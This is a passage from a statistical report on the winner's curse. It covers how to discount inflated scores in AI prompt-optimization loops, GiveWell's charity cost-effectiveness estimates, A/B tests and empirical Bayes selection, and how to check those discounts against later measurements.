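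Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in the validation scores of GEPA, a prompt optimizer. With 16 validation tasks, the scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, but the real gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, the scores implied a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse. With 256 tasks, implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

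### Scoring the current version again

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, compares loops that store the current version's score with loops that score both versions afresh at every comparison. Fresh scoring removes a lucky version's advantage, but new errors still let some worse versions in. In the long run, the chance of finding the loop at a candidate is proportional to

(how often unselected editing would produce it) × exp(β × true value).

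A larger β means stricter selection. For small edits and symmetric errors, β is four times the density at zero of the difference between two scoring errors. The derivation also assumes that the editing process is statistically reversible. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, β is 1.13/σ. If unselected editing gives true values a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², the loop levels off at m + βτ².

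With a mean of 50 and standard deviations of 10 for both true values and errors, the loop levels off at 61.3, however long it runs. Using four times as many independent tests halves the standard deviation of the errors and raises the level to 72.6.

Because β depends only on the density at zero, this result also holds for heavy-tailed errors. Student's t errors with an index of 3 and the same standard deviation give a higher level, 65.9, because most of them are small. If the loop rescores the current version for each comparison, an enormous error affects only one comparison. If the loop stores scores instead, the same error can block every later candidate. Rescoring is therefore safer when errors may have a heavy tail, although it doesn't remove persistent errors. If edits are large, one big error can still let in a very bad version that takes many steps to repair.

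With normal errors, storing scores can produce better candidates than using fresh ones. In one of Li's simulations, the scoring errors and the true values of versions edited without selection both had a standard deviation of 1. After 8,192 evaluations, the current version's true value was 3.52 with stored scores and 1.14 with fresh ones. But the stored score was 3.62 too high, so reporting it without a discount would give about twice the true value.

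Li then tested the theory on programs that Claude models wrote to pack items into bins, using six runs per condition and predictions fixed in advance. Larger test batches led to better programs in six of the seven settings, which included one route-planning task. The theory was less accurate in predicting how much the programs would improve. After 150 steps, loops that edited existing programs had achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain, and loops that wrote new programs had achieved 109% to 119%. Runs from different starting programs hadn't reached a common level after 300 steps. The formula is therefore useful for judging whether more tests would help, but not for setting a precise discount.

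A separate exploratory run with up to 400 evaluations showed no advantage from storing scores. With one test per comparison, the stored score exceeded true quality by three times the improvement from using 64 tests.

### Predicting the effect of each edit

Asking why an edit should work is another way to distinguish a real improvement from a lucky score. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent improves the program around a fixed language model while keeping a document of its beliefs about what limits performance. Before each test, the agent predicts which tasks an edit will help. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the results and revises the document. In one case, a score changed but the logs contained no sign that the edit had taken effect, so the agent didn't count the change as evidence.

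The control agent received the same logs, scores and earlier programs, but no instructions to make predictions or keep the document. The table compares gains over the initial program, in percentage points, on the tasks used for selection ("reported") and on separate tasks ("real").

| Benchmark | Control, reported | Control, real | With predictions, reported | With predictions, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
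| LongMemEval (conversation memory) | 43.0 | 38.5 | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| LoCoMo (conversation memory) | 12.4 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 15.8 |
| GAIA (tool use) | 2.5 | 6.0 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 20.0 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.5 | −0.7 | 10.0 | 1.5 |

The agent that made predictions had a larger real gain than the control on every benchmark, but its reported gains still needed a discount on four of the five. On AppWorld, its reported gain was 23 points too high, compared with 13 for the control.

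Each row compares only one run per method, and the real gain on each of the two memory benchmarks is the best of three candidates' gains on the separate tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran three shorter trials of each method on LongMemEval. The best selection scores averaged 46.7% with predictions and 43.0% without, but runs of the same method differed by as much as 13 points.

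## How charity evaluators discount cost-effectiveness estimates

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where donors should give, has made the longest-running practical attempt to discount extreme estimates without knowing the error distribution. It estimates how much good a program does per dollar, usually as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to poor households as cash. A typical estimate combines trial results with rough figures for costs and disease rates, and GiveWell rarely learns the true values. A lot of money depends on these estimates. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation had committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028.

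### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for discounting. Some donors ranked charities by explicit expected-value formulas, even when many of the inputs were guesses. Karnofsky objected that such rankings don't account for the strength of the evidence. Someone who chose restaurants this way would prefer one with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

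The review site BeerAdvocate avoided this by adding ten imaginary average reviews to each beer's total. For a beer with v reviews averaging R, on a site where the average beer scores 3.66,

adjusted rating = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10).

Three five-star reviews then give a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. This is ordinary shrinkage with a reliability of v/(v + 10), where v is the number of reviews. The site did not explain why it chose ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when the site lowered the number.

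Charity estimates don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed using a normal distribution for both the prior and the estimate's error. Dario Amodei worked out the posterior, which is the normal formula used throughout this report. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 is reduced to 5 when its error has a standard deviation of 1, and to about 0.1 when the error's standard deviation is 10.

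Karnofsky also criticized donors who multiply a suspicious estimate by an arbitrary fraction. If a charity claims a value of one million on this scale, a donor who allows for a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still values the charity at 100. The normal formula values it at about one millionth if the error is as large as the claim.

Yet Karnofsky thought that evaluators could rarely do this calculation formally, because people disagree about whether the prior should describe deworming charities, health charities or all charities. David Barry, commenting on the post, showed how much the prior's spread matters. In his example, an estimate of $100 per life saved is at the edge of the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they span a factor of ten, it spends about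 $260.

### When larger claims are less reliable

In a follow-up later that year, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky assumed that an estimate of X has an error standard deviation of X. A claim twice as large is then twice as uncertain. With the same standard normal prior, the reliability is 1/(1 + X²), so

adjusted value = X / (1 + X²).

The slope of this curve is (1 − X²)/(1 + X²)², which is positive below X = 1 and negative above it. The adjusted value therefore peaks at 0.5 when X = 1, and raising the claim beyond that lowers the charity's adjusted value.

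The peak adjusted value is higher when independent estimates agree. If K independent estimates all equal X, their average has an error variance of X²/K, so the adjusted value is KX/(K + X²). This peaks at √K/2 when X = √K.

| Estimate X | One estimate | Four independent estimates | Sixteen independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
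| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Karnofsky concluded that when evidence is poor, an evaluator should examine a charity from many angles instead of refining one calculation. Repeating the calculation helps less than the table suggests, because formal estimates for the same charity tend to share data and simplifying assumptions.

For large estimates, the curve falls roughly as 1/X, much as it does with Student's t errors. But Karnofsky assumes normal errors, so the curve falls only because he also assumes that larger claims are less reliable. An evaluator who knows that an estimate of 10 came from careful work, with an error standard deviation of 1, can still value the charity at 5. If the errors had the same standard deviation but heavy tails, an estimate that extreme would barely affect the valuation.

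The result also depends on how fast the error grows with the claim. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted that the error's standard deviation grows in proportion to the claim, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. Using X/2 gives the same values as the column for four estimates, so the adjusted value still falls for large claims. With the square root, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising toward 1. In general, the adjusted value falls only if the standard deviation grows faster than the square root of the claim. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the true value is zero or less should stay about the same however large the claim is, which requires the standard deviation to grow in proportion to the claim.

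### Whether the discount rules out high-stakes causes

Karnofsky's model assigns almost no value to charities that make enormous claims on thin evidence, including many that try to prevent human extinction. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that this conclusion comes from an extreme prior. Under a standard normal prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0, so hardly any evidence could establish a value that high. Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's follow-up, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones, a difference that would be practically impossible under a normal prior. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior is unreasonable for quantities such as lives saved, but considered a log-normal prior defensible.

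The reply gives an example in which a high estimate barely raises an invention's expected value. The invention is worthless with probability 49.99%, worth 1 with probability 50%, and worth 100 with probability 0.01%. An analysis finds the correct value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If it reports 100, the expected value rises from 0.51 to 0.54. But if the prior probability is 1% for a value of 100 and 49% for a worthless invention, the same report raises the expected value from 1.5 to 4.4.

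Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than 1/X. The reply shows that high-stakes charities can remain competitive even if it does. Suppose the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars follows a power law with index 1.5 and a minimum of 10. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second group is a hundred times as effective and a thousand times as rare, so the evidence for a charity in that group needs to be only about ten times as strong to make up the difference.

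That leaves open whether anyone has such evidence. Karnofsky's impression was that many calculations had predicted enormous value but few of those predictions had come true. A donor can therefore discount high-stakes claims very heavily, but could justify ignoring them altogether only with a prior that past successes contradict.

The reply also warns against counting a prior twice. If an analyst has already lowered an estimate because excellent charities are rare, a reader with the same prior should not lower it again.

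### GiveWell's adjustments to inputs

GiveWell now builds most of its skepticism into the inputs of its models. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, gives these multipliers for the effects measured in studies:

| Program | Measured effect | Multiplier | GiveWell's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming children | Higher income as adults | 0.13 | No replication elsewhere, and much smaller effects on outcomes such as years of schooling |
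| Vitamin A supplements | Fewer child deaths | 0.74 | Older trials, and smaller effects on measles and diarrhea than the fall in deaths would suggest |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Less malaria | Close to 1 | Well-run randomized trials with consistent results |

The deworming study found that adult income rose by 10%, which GiveWell's model multiplies by 0.13 to get about 1.3%. If the true effects and the errors are normally distributed and the prior mean is zero, this multiplier implies that the standard deviation of the errors is about 2.6 times that of the true effects. For vitamin A, the same ratio is about 0.6. GiveWell sets these multipliers by judgment and doesn't specify a prior distribution.

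GiveWell adjusts the inputs rather than discounting the final cost-effectiveness estimate because its researchers find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a program could be 20 times as good as giving cash. Adjusting the inputs also gives them a usable best guess for each one. They think errors in individual inputs would be easier to miss if they corrected only the final figure.

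The method works only if researchers apply it to every noisy input, and GiveWell found cases where its own researchers had not. To estimate how much insecticide resistance weakens mosquito nets, they had averaged each country's laboratory tests, whose results often ranged from 0% to 100%. This lowered the nets' estimated effectiveness by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighboring Nigeria, which made nets look twice as effective in Nigeria. GiveWell thinks this difference was mostly noise and may have directed money away from Chad. It planned to pull such estimates toward a regional average or use a model that does so.

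GiveWell admits it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring the estimates closer to the truth, because it typically can't observe the true values. It has since begun to compare the results of past grants with its predictions. But a researcher explains in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that a review of a vaccination program could check only costs and enrollment, not whether the program had reduced deaths.

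The 2023 multipliers could also be revised. GiveWell (2026) describes new research into vitamin A, prompted partly by the age of most of the trials and partly by a more recent large trial in India that found a much smaller effect. The original trials took place 30 to 40 years ago, when vitamin A deficiency and infectious disease were more common. A multiplier for the quality of those trials doesn't by itself correct for changes in the population since then.

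### Haber's percentile rule

In a prize-winning 2022 entry to GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, Noah Haber argued that GiveWell was still favoring uncertain programs. Haber recommended giving every input a probability distribution and running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the inputs and calculates the result. GiveWell would then rank programs by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. In its response, GiveWell acknowledged that it made ad hoc adjustments and had no general rule for penalizing uncertainty.

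GiveWell replied in 2023 that using a low percentile over-corrects estimates that researchers have already adjusted. Suppose program C has a posterior mean of 10 times cash with a standard deviation of 2, and program D has a posterior mean of 12 with a standard deviation of 6. For a normal distribution, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, which is 8.3 for C and 7.0 for D. Haber's rule therefore picks C, although D does more good on average. In GiveWell's own example, a net program in Uganda has a best guess of 18 times cash and a 25th percentile of 7, so the rule would value it at 7 or less.

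Haber's rule has a different problem if the inputs are raw, because it discounts ordinary candidates too much and the likely winners too little. In the points example, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10, the rule subtracts 8.4 points from every score. The correct discount is 5 points for a score of 60, 18 for a score of 86 and 30 for a score of 110. The rule does penalize less reliable scores, as Haber intended, but the penalty doesn't depend on how far the score is from the prior mean.

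GiveWell says that if it corrected the final estimate instead, it would first remove the adjustments to inputs and then shrink the result toward a prior for that program. This would avoid both problems, but it would require the priors that GiveWell finds hardest to judge. GiveWell is right that a further penalty is a mistake where the inputs are posterior means. However, the insecticide example shows that some inputs weren't, and Haber's concern was justified for those.

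Simulation can be useful even to someone who rejects the percentile rule. A commenter on the contest results gave the example of a text-message reminder that is worth $2 and costs either $0.10 or $1. Dividing the value by the average cost gives 3.6, while averaging the two possible ratios gives 11. If the two costs are equally likely, 11 is the expected value per dollar for a fixed budget. Combining best guesses for the inputs can therefore give the wrong answer. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* adds that distributions let an evaluator calculate which inputs are most worth further research. GiveWell agreed to use simulations for some programs but planned to keep ranking programs by its best guess. Neither method accounts for benefits or harms that the model leaves out.

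Double counting can also happen when one organization uses another's estimates. Coefficient Giving found that GiveWell generally makes more explicit downward adjustments than Coefficient Giving does, but also includes more secondary benefits. When Coefficient Giving revised its conversion between the two organizations' units, GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% more favorable.

### Doubts about formal corrections

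Chris Smith, who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses, doubted that Bayesian corrections could solve the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman. The term means replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be harder, often because it needs something people don't have. In this case, they lack a record of past estimates and measured results from which to build a prior.

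Chris Smith also rejected Karnofsky's use of intuition as a prior. He argued that anyone who can draw a prior distribution can do the calculation, however poorly they can justify the prior. Calling a judgment Bayesian when the person can't draw a prior makes it sound more rigorous than it is. The post describes someone who gives a speculative technology a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. If success were worth 10,000 units, the expected value would go from 1 to 100 and then to 10 units without any new evidence.

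The post recommends using several different models, consulting experts, and funding work whose results will test the models. It gives no formula to replace the Bayesian one, so a funder who follows this advice still has to decide how much to discount an estimate. A rough answer is often enough. If a program's raw estimate is 60 times cash and the funder requires 10 times, the program qualifies when the right multiplier is above about 0.17. The funder only has to judge whether the multiplier is above that threshold, and can put more work into cases close to it.

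### When the ranking survives

Some people argue that a funder needs only the right ranking, and that the ranking is reliable if true cost-effectiveness has a heavier tail than the errors. The best programs are then so much more cost-effective than the rest that only an extremely large error could make a poor program rank among them.

This works when all the estimates are equally reliable. Suppose true cost-effectiveness follows a power law with index α, and the error multiplies the true value by a log-normal factor, as it might when an estimate is a product of several uncertain inputs. Let σ be the standard deviation of the factor's logarithm. On a log scale, the power-law prior lowers the center of the posterior by ασ², and converting back to an average adds σ²/2. Well above the minimum possible value,

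share of the estimate to keep = exp[−(α − ½)σ²].

The share of an estimate that the funder should keep doesn't depend on the estimate's size, so programs with equally reliable estimates stay in the same order. With an index of 1.5, the funder should keep 62% of an estimate that is typically off by a factor of 2, but only 15% of one that is typically off by a factor of 4. The second estimate must therefore be more than four times as high as the first to deserve the same rank.

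Haber raised the problem that some estimates are less reliable than others, and this problem remains even if true values have a heavy tail. A funder who compares programs against cash transfers needs to know the size of the discount as well as the ranking.

### What transfers to AI-scored candidates

Checking a large claim against its intermediate effects is also useful for judging AI-generated candidates. GiveWell doubts the deworming result partly because schooling changed so little. If an AI-written change appears to make a program ten times faster but affects only code that takes up 20% of the running time, the true speedup can't exceed 1.25 times. The measured speedup must come from something else, such as a flaw in the test.

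The warning about double counting applies too, because a language model told to score proposals skeptically may already be discounting them. The chooser should compare its scores with known true values before shrinking them further. Karnofsky's table also supports looking for independent evidence, although several judges built on similar models may share errors, just as charity estimates share data.

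His rule that larger claims are less reliable is harder to apply to AI-generated candidates. It may suit proposals whose authors, human or AI, predict their own impact, since an extravagant prediction usually rests on more guesswork. But a reward model scores every answer by the same procedure, so there is no general reason for its error to grow in proportion to the score. The chooser would need labeled candidates to check whether it does.

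GiveWell's method also depends on having few enough options that its researchers can spend months on a program. A system that generates 10,000 candidates can give most of them only an automatic score. Examining a shortlist closely helps only if it contains good candidates, and if one in 1,000 of these candidates gets an enormously inflated score, those candidates alone can fill a shortlist of ten. The chooser can reduce this risk by drawing the shortlist at random from a larger top-scoring group.

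On the other hand, the true value of a generated program or answer is often easy to establish, whereas GiveWell may never learn the true effect of deworming on income. Where labels of true value are available, the chooser can measure how much to discount a high score and relies less on a multiplier set by judgment.

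## Checking the discount after the choice

GiveWell seldom learns how much good a program did, so it can't easily test its discounts. A chooser who can measure winners again can. For each winner, calculate

gap = new measurement − posterior mean.

The error in the new measurement must average zero and be independent of the error in the first score. If the discount is right, the gap between the new measurement and the discounted score then averages zero, both across all winners and within each band of original scores, such as 80 to 89. Each band needs its own check because a discount that is too large in one band and too small in another can cancel out in the overall average.

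The bands have to be based on the winners' original scores. Grouping winners by their new measurements would select for upward errors a second time, so even a perfect discount would look too harsh in the top bands.

### What different gaps mean

Suppose the chooser in the points example halves every score's excess over 50. The table shows the average gap that each of four mistakes would produce.

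| What the chooser overlooked | Score 70 | Score 80 | Score 90 | Score 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer adds 10 points to every candidate | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Errors have a standard deviation of 15, not 10 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −12 |
| Errors have a heavy tail (Student's t, index 3) | +2 | 0 | −7 | −22 |
| True values have a heavy tail (Student's t, index 3) | −2 | 0 | +7 | +22 |

A constant gap means that an average is wrong. The scorer may overrate every candidate, or the prior mean may be too high. Either way, the chooser can add the gap to every estimate.

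If the gap grows in proportion to the score's distance from the prior mean, the reliability is wrong. In the second row, the gap falls by 0.19 points for each point of score, so the chooser should keep 31% of the excess instead of 50%.

In the third row, the estimates are about right up to 80 and then much too high. No fixed fraction can correct this, because the true posterior mean falls as the score rises. Errors that are widest on poor candidates can cause the same fall, but the chooser can correct the estimates for that pool without knowing the cause.

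### An example with invented data

The following numbers are invented. A team has re-measured 400 past winners with fresh, independent tests whose errors have a standard deviation of 10.

| Original score | Winners | Average posterior mean | Average new measurement | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 250 | 62 | 64 | +2 | 0.8 |
| 80–89 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 90–99 | 36 | 72 | 65 | −7 | 2.0 |
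| 100 and above | 14 | 80 | 60 | −20 | 3.3 |

The 14 highest-scoring winners were worth 20 points less than estimated, but the average gap over all 400 winners is −0.1, so a team that checked only the overall average would conclude its discount was sound. Those 14 were also worth less than the winners that scored in the 80s, so the team should change which candidates it picks as well as the values it reports.

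The number of winners needed depends on how much individual gaps vary. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap at the usual 5% significance level,

winners needed ≈ 8 × (posterior variance + error variance of the new measurement) / gap².

In the points example with normal errors, the posterior variance is 50 and a new score has an error variance of 100.

| Average gap to detect | Winners needed, one new score each | Winners needed, true values known |
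|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12 | 4 |
| 5 points | 48 | 16 |
| 2 points | 300 | 100 |
| 1 point | 1,200 | 400 |

These numbers apply to each band separately. If the team can collect only a fixed number of new scores and has plenty of winners, it learns more by scoring many winners once than a few winners repeatedly.

Heavy tails can greatly increase the number of winners the test needs. When true values and errors both follow a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a candidate that scores 110 is probably worth either about 50 or about 110, so detecting a gap of 5 points at that score takes about 260 winners instead of 48.

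### The test on real experiments

Deng, Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,026 experiments by one product team (*On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, 2021). They split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then selected the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that an estimate at least that extreme would occur less than 10% of the time if there were no effect. Because they selected on the first half alone, the second half gave an unbiased new measurement of each effect.

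Small estimates shrank almost to zero in the second half, while the largest shrank only slightly. This pattern is expected when true effects are heavy-tailed and errors are nearly normal, as at Bing. Estimates also shrank more in experiments with fewer than 20 million users.

A separate test on 519 experiments shows why an overall check isn't enough. Without a discount, the 95% intervals for a measure of user engagement contained the second half's result 93% of the time. Among the 34 experiments with p-values below 0.01, the intervals contained it only 82% of the time.

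### Correcting the winner without a prior

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) corrects the winner's estimate without assuming anything about how true values are distributed. It does assume normal errors with a known variance, which is reasonable for averages over many people.

In the simplest case, with independent errors, the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. Given the runner-up's score, the winner's score therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up cut off. The method looks for the true value μ that would put the observed score exactly at the median of this cut-off distribution:

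1 − Φ((winner's score − μ)/σ) = ½ × [1 − Φ((runner-up's score − μ)/σ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The result is median-unbiased, meaning that it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing ½ with other fractions gives the ends of a confidence interval.

For a winner that scores 86 with an error standard deviation of 10, the estimate depends heavily on the runner-up:

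| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 60 | 86 |
| 76 | 83 |
| 81 | 75 |
| 84 | 53 |

The posterior mean is 68 in all four cases. The two methods differ because the posterior mean is the average true value of candidates that score 86, while the median-unbiased estimate would be too high half the time if someone rescored the same pool many times and estimated the winner's true value each time. Being too high half the time doesn't guarantee a zero gap within a band of scores, so the median-unbiased estimate can fail the band test even when its assumptions hold.

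A close runner-up also makes the confidence interval very wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method. It first calculates a range for each option, wide enough that there is a 99.5% probability that every option's true value lies within its range. It then requires the winner's estimate to lie within the winner's range. They applied both the hybrid and the original method to neighbourhoods chosen for the high adult incomes of children who grew up there. On average, the raw estimates implied a gain of 12.25 percentile points in adult income. The hybrid reduced this to 10.27, and the original method to 8.19. The intervals were 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the original method.

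Andrews and colleagues also re-examined JOBSTART, a job-training program tested at 13 sites in the United States. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, far more than any other. When the government copied its approach at 12 new sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The correction changed the San Jose estimate by no more than $3, because the runner-up was so far behind. They conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the poor results at the new sites, and that the program probably worked differently there. They had to estimate the standard errors indirectly, but reached the same conclusion when they made the errors much larger.

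That conclusion depends on the errors being normally distributed. If a reward model gives one candidate 110 and the runner-up 80, the method estimates the winner's value at 110, but with the heavy-tailed errors in the points example, that candidate is worth 58 on average. The method discounts least when the winner is far ahead, which is when an occasional enormous error does the most damage. The method suits pass rates over many independent tests better than single judgments by a reward model.

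Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a large correction in an experiment on matching donations to a charity. The corrected estimate for the best offer was below the ordinary confidence interval. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024) extend the approach to several winners at once, as when a funder supports the top five proposals.

### A separate shrinkage factor for each experiment

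Researchers at Meta designed a discount for experiments whose true effects may have a heavy tail. Their paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, gives each true effect a normal prior with mean 0 and variance λτ. Meta estimates τ from past experiments, while λ is specific to each experiment. Allowing λ to vary turns the prior into a Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1.

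To avoid heavy computation, the method sets λ directly from the estimate x. With error variance σ², the discount is

4σ²x / (x² + τ + 4σ²).

For large estimates, this shrinks roughly as 4σ²/x. The table applies it to the points example, measuring x from the average of 50 and setting both τ and σ² to 100.

| Score | Hybrid shrinkage | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53 | 55 |
| 70 | 61 | 60 |
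| 90 | 82 | 70 |
| 110 | 104 | 80 |

The researchers simulated experiments that passed a significance test. When the prior was right, ordinary shrinkage with one factor for all experiments did best. When true effects had a very heavy tail, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates, and the hybrid method did much better than both. The hybrid also beat the raw estimates when the prior mean was wrong and when the experiments had to pass a second test that the analysis ignored. In that last case, the hybrid was less biased than ordinary shrinkage when the two outcomes were strongly correlated, but its squared error was larger.

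Meta then used 167 real experiments that it had repeated on new samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error, measured against the repeat results, by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The true improvement is probably larger, because the repeat results have their own errors, which no discount can remove. The 2025 version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* adds that the 90% intervals contained the repeat result 91% or 92% of the time under all three methods, including the raw estimates, so interval coverage alone would not have shown which discount was best.

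The researchers recommend predictive checks for monitoring. The analyst draws possible true effects from an experiment's posterior, adds new random errors to simulate repeats of the experiment, and compares these with the real repeats. If the real repeats often fall outside the simulated range, the prior or the error distribution is wrong.

A scorer with heavy-tailed errors would fail such a check badly under this method. The method discounts a score of 110 to 104, but the average true value in the heavy-tailed-error example is 58.

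### Learning the prior from past experiments

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the results of many past experiments. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2023) studies how well these methods choose. It fits three kinds of prior to the effects on click rates in 4,677 tests of headlines and images from the website Upworthy. The normal prior had tails that were too thin, but a mixture of normal distributions with different widths and a prior of unrestricted shape both fitted well.

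Coey and Hung then treated the fitted mixture as the truth, simulated new experiments and selected the top 10% by posterior mean. They compared each method's selections with those of someone who knew the true prior. With 1,000 experiments, the loss from estimating the mixture was as low as one ten-thousandth of the standard error, averaged over all the experiments. The unrestricted prior had a somewhat larger loss. A normal prior did better than ranking the raw estimates, but its loss didn't approach zero as the number of experiments grew.

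They also prove that if the error in the estimated prior is proportional to r, the loss is at most proportional to r². Halving the error in the prior therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. A slightly wrong prior changes the selection only for candidates close to the cutoff, and swapping two such candidates adds little to the loss. The proof assumes normal errors with known standard deviations that are unrelated to the true effects.

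Estimating the winners' values is harder. Deng and colleagues simulated experiments in which 90% of the changes had no effect and the rest had heavy-tailed effects. With 100 past experiments to learn from, the typical error for the most significant results was 3.7 with a normal prior, 1.9 with no discount, and 1.6 with a prior that combined zero effects, a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution. With 1,000 past experiments, the normal prior's error was still 2.9. They found the three-part prior needed only about 50 past experiments.

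### Accurate estimates and good choices

A method can give accurate values for the winners and still pick the wrong ones. Berman and colleagues express the relationship as an identity:

winner's score − winner's true value = (winner's score − best candidate's true value) + regret.

Suppose the winner scored 86 but is truly worth 68, while the best candidate in the pool is worth 72. The winner's score is 18 points too high. It is 14 points above the best candidate's true value, and the other 4 points are regret, the value lost by not choosing the best candidate. Lowering the estimate to 68 makes the report accurate but doesn't recover those 4 points.

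Andrews and colleagues' correction takes the choice as given by design. Coey and Hung's method is meant to help make the choice, and it can do so even when its estimates are somewhat inaccurate.

Some corrections improve the estimate but make the choice worse. In simulations based on JOBSTART, choosing with half of the data and estimating with the other half lowered the chosen site's true effect by $514, or about 26%, because the best site is harder to identify with less data. Berman and colleagues likewise found that the uncorrected estimates led to the best choices whenever the options differed, even when another method gave more accurate values. A team that can take new measurements avoids this trade-off by choosing with all of its original data and measuring the winner afterwards.

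### How the check can go wrong

Scoring the winner again with the same scorer repeats that scorer's persistent errors, which makes a sound discount look too large. For a winner that first scored 86, the second score is on average 9 points above the discounted score if half of the error variance is persistent, and 18 points above if all of it is. The new measurement should come from something that doesn't share the scorer's mistakes, such as use in practice or new tests written by someone else.

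Measuring only the winners can show that they were overrated, but not whether other candidates were better. In the invented example, the team could see that scores above 100 were a bad sign only because some pools had produced winners in the 80s. If every winner had scored above 100, the team would have needed to measure some losing candidates too. Measuring a random sample of runners-up would show how much value the team lost through its choices.

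A gap between the two measurements can also appear because the winner changed in between, as may have happened when other sites copied the San Jose program. If a generated plan fails after people alter it, the failure doesn't show that the original score was wrong.

Each new version of the generator or scorer needs its own check. If a new generator raises the average true value from 50 to 60, the old discount will underrate winners by 5 points in every band. If developers train the generator against the scorer, high scores may become much less reliable, and earlier checks won't detect the change. A team that re-measures ten winners a month needs about five months to detect a 5-point gap, so if it changes its generator every month, it will never have enough winners from one version.
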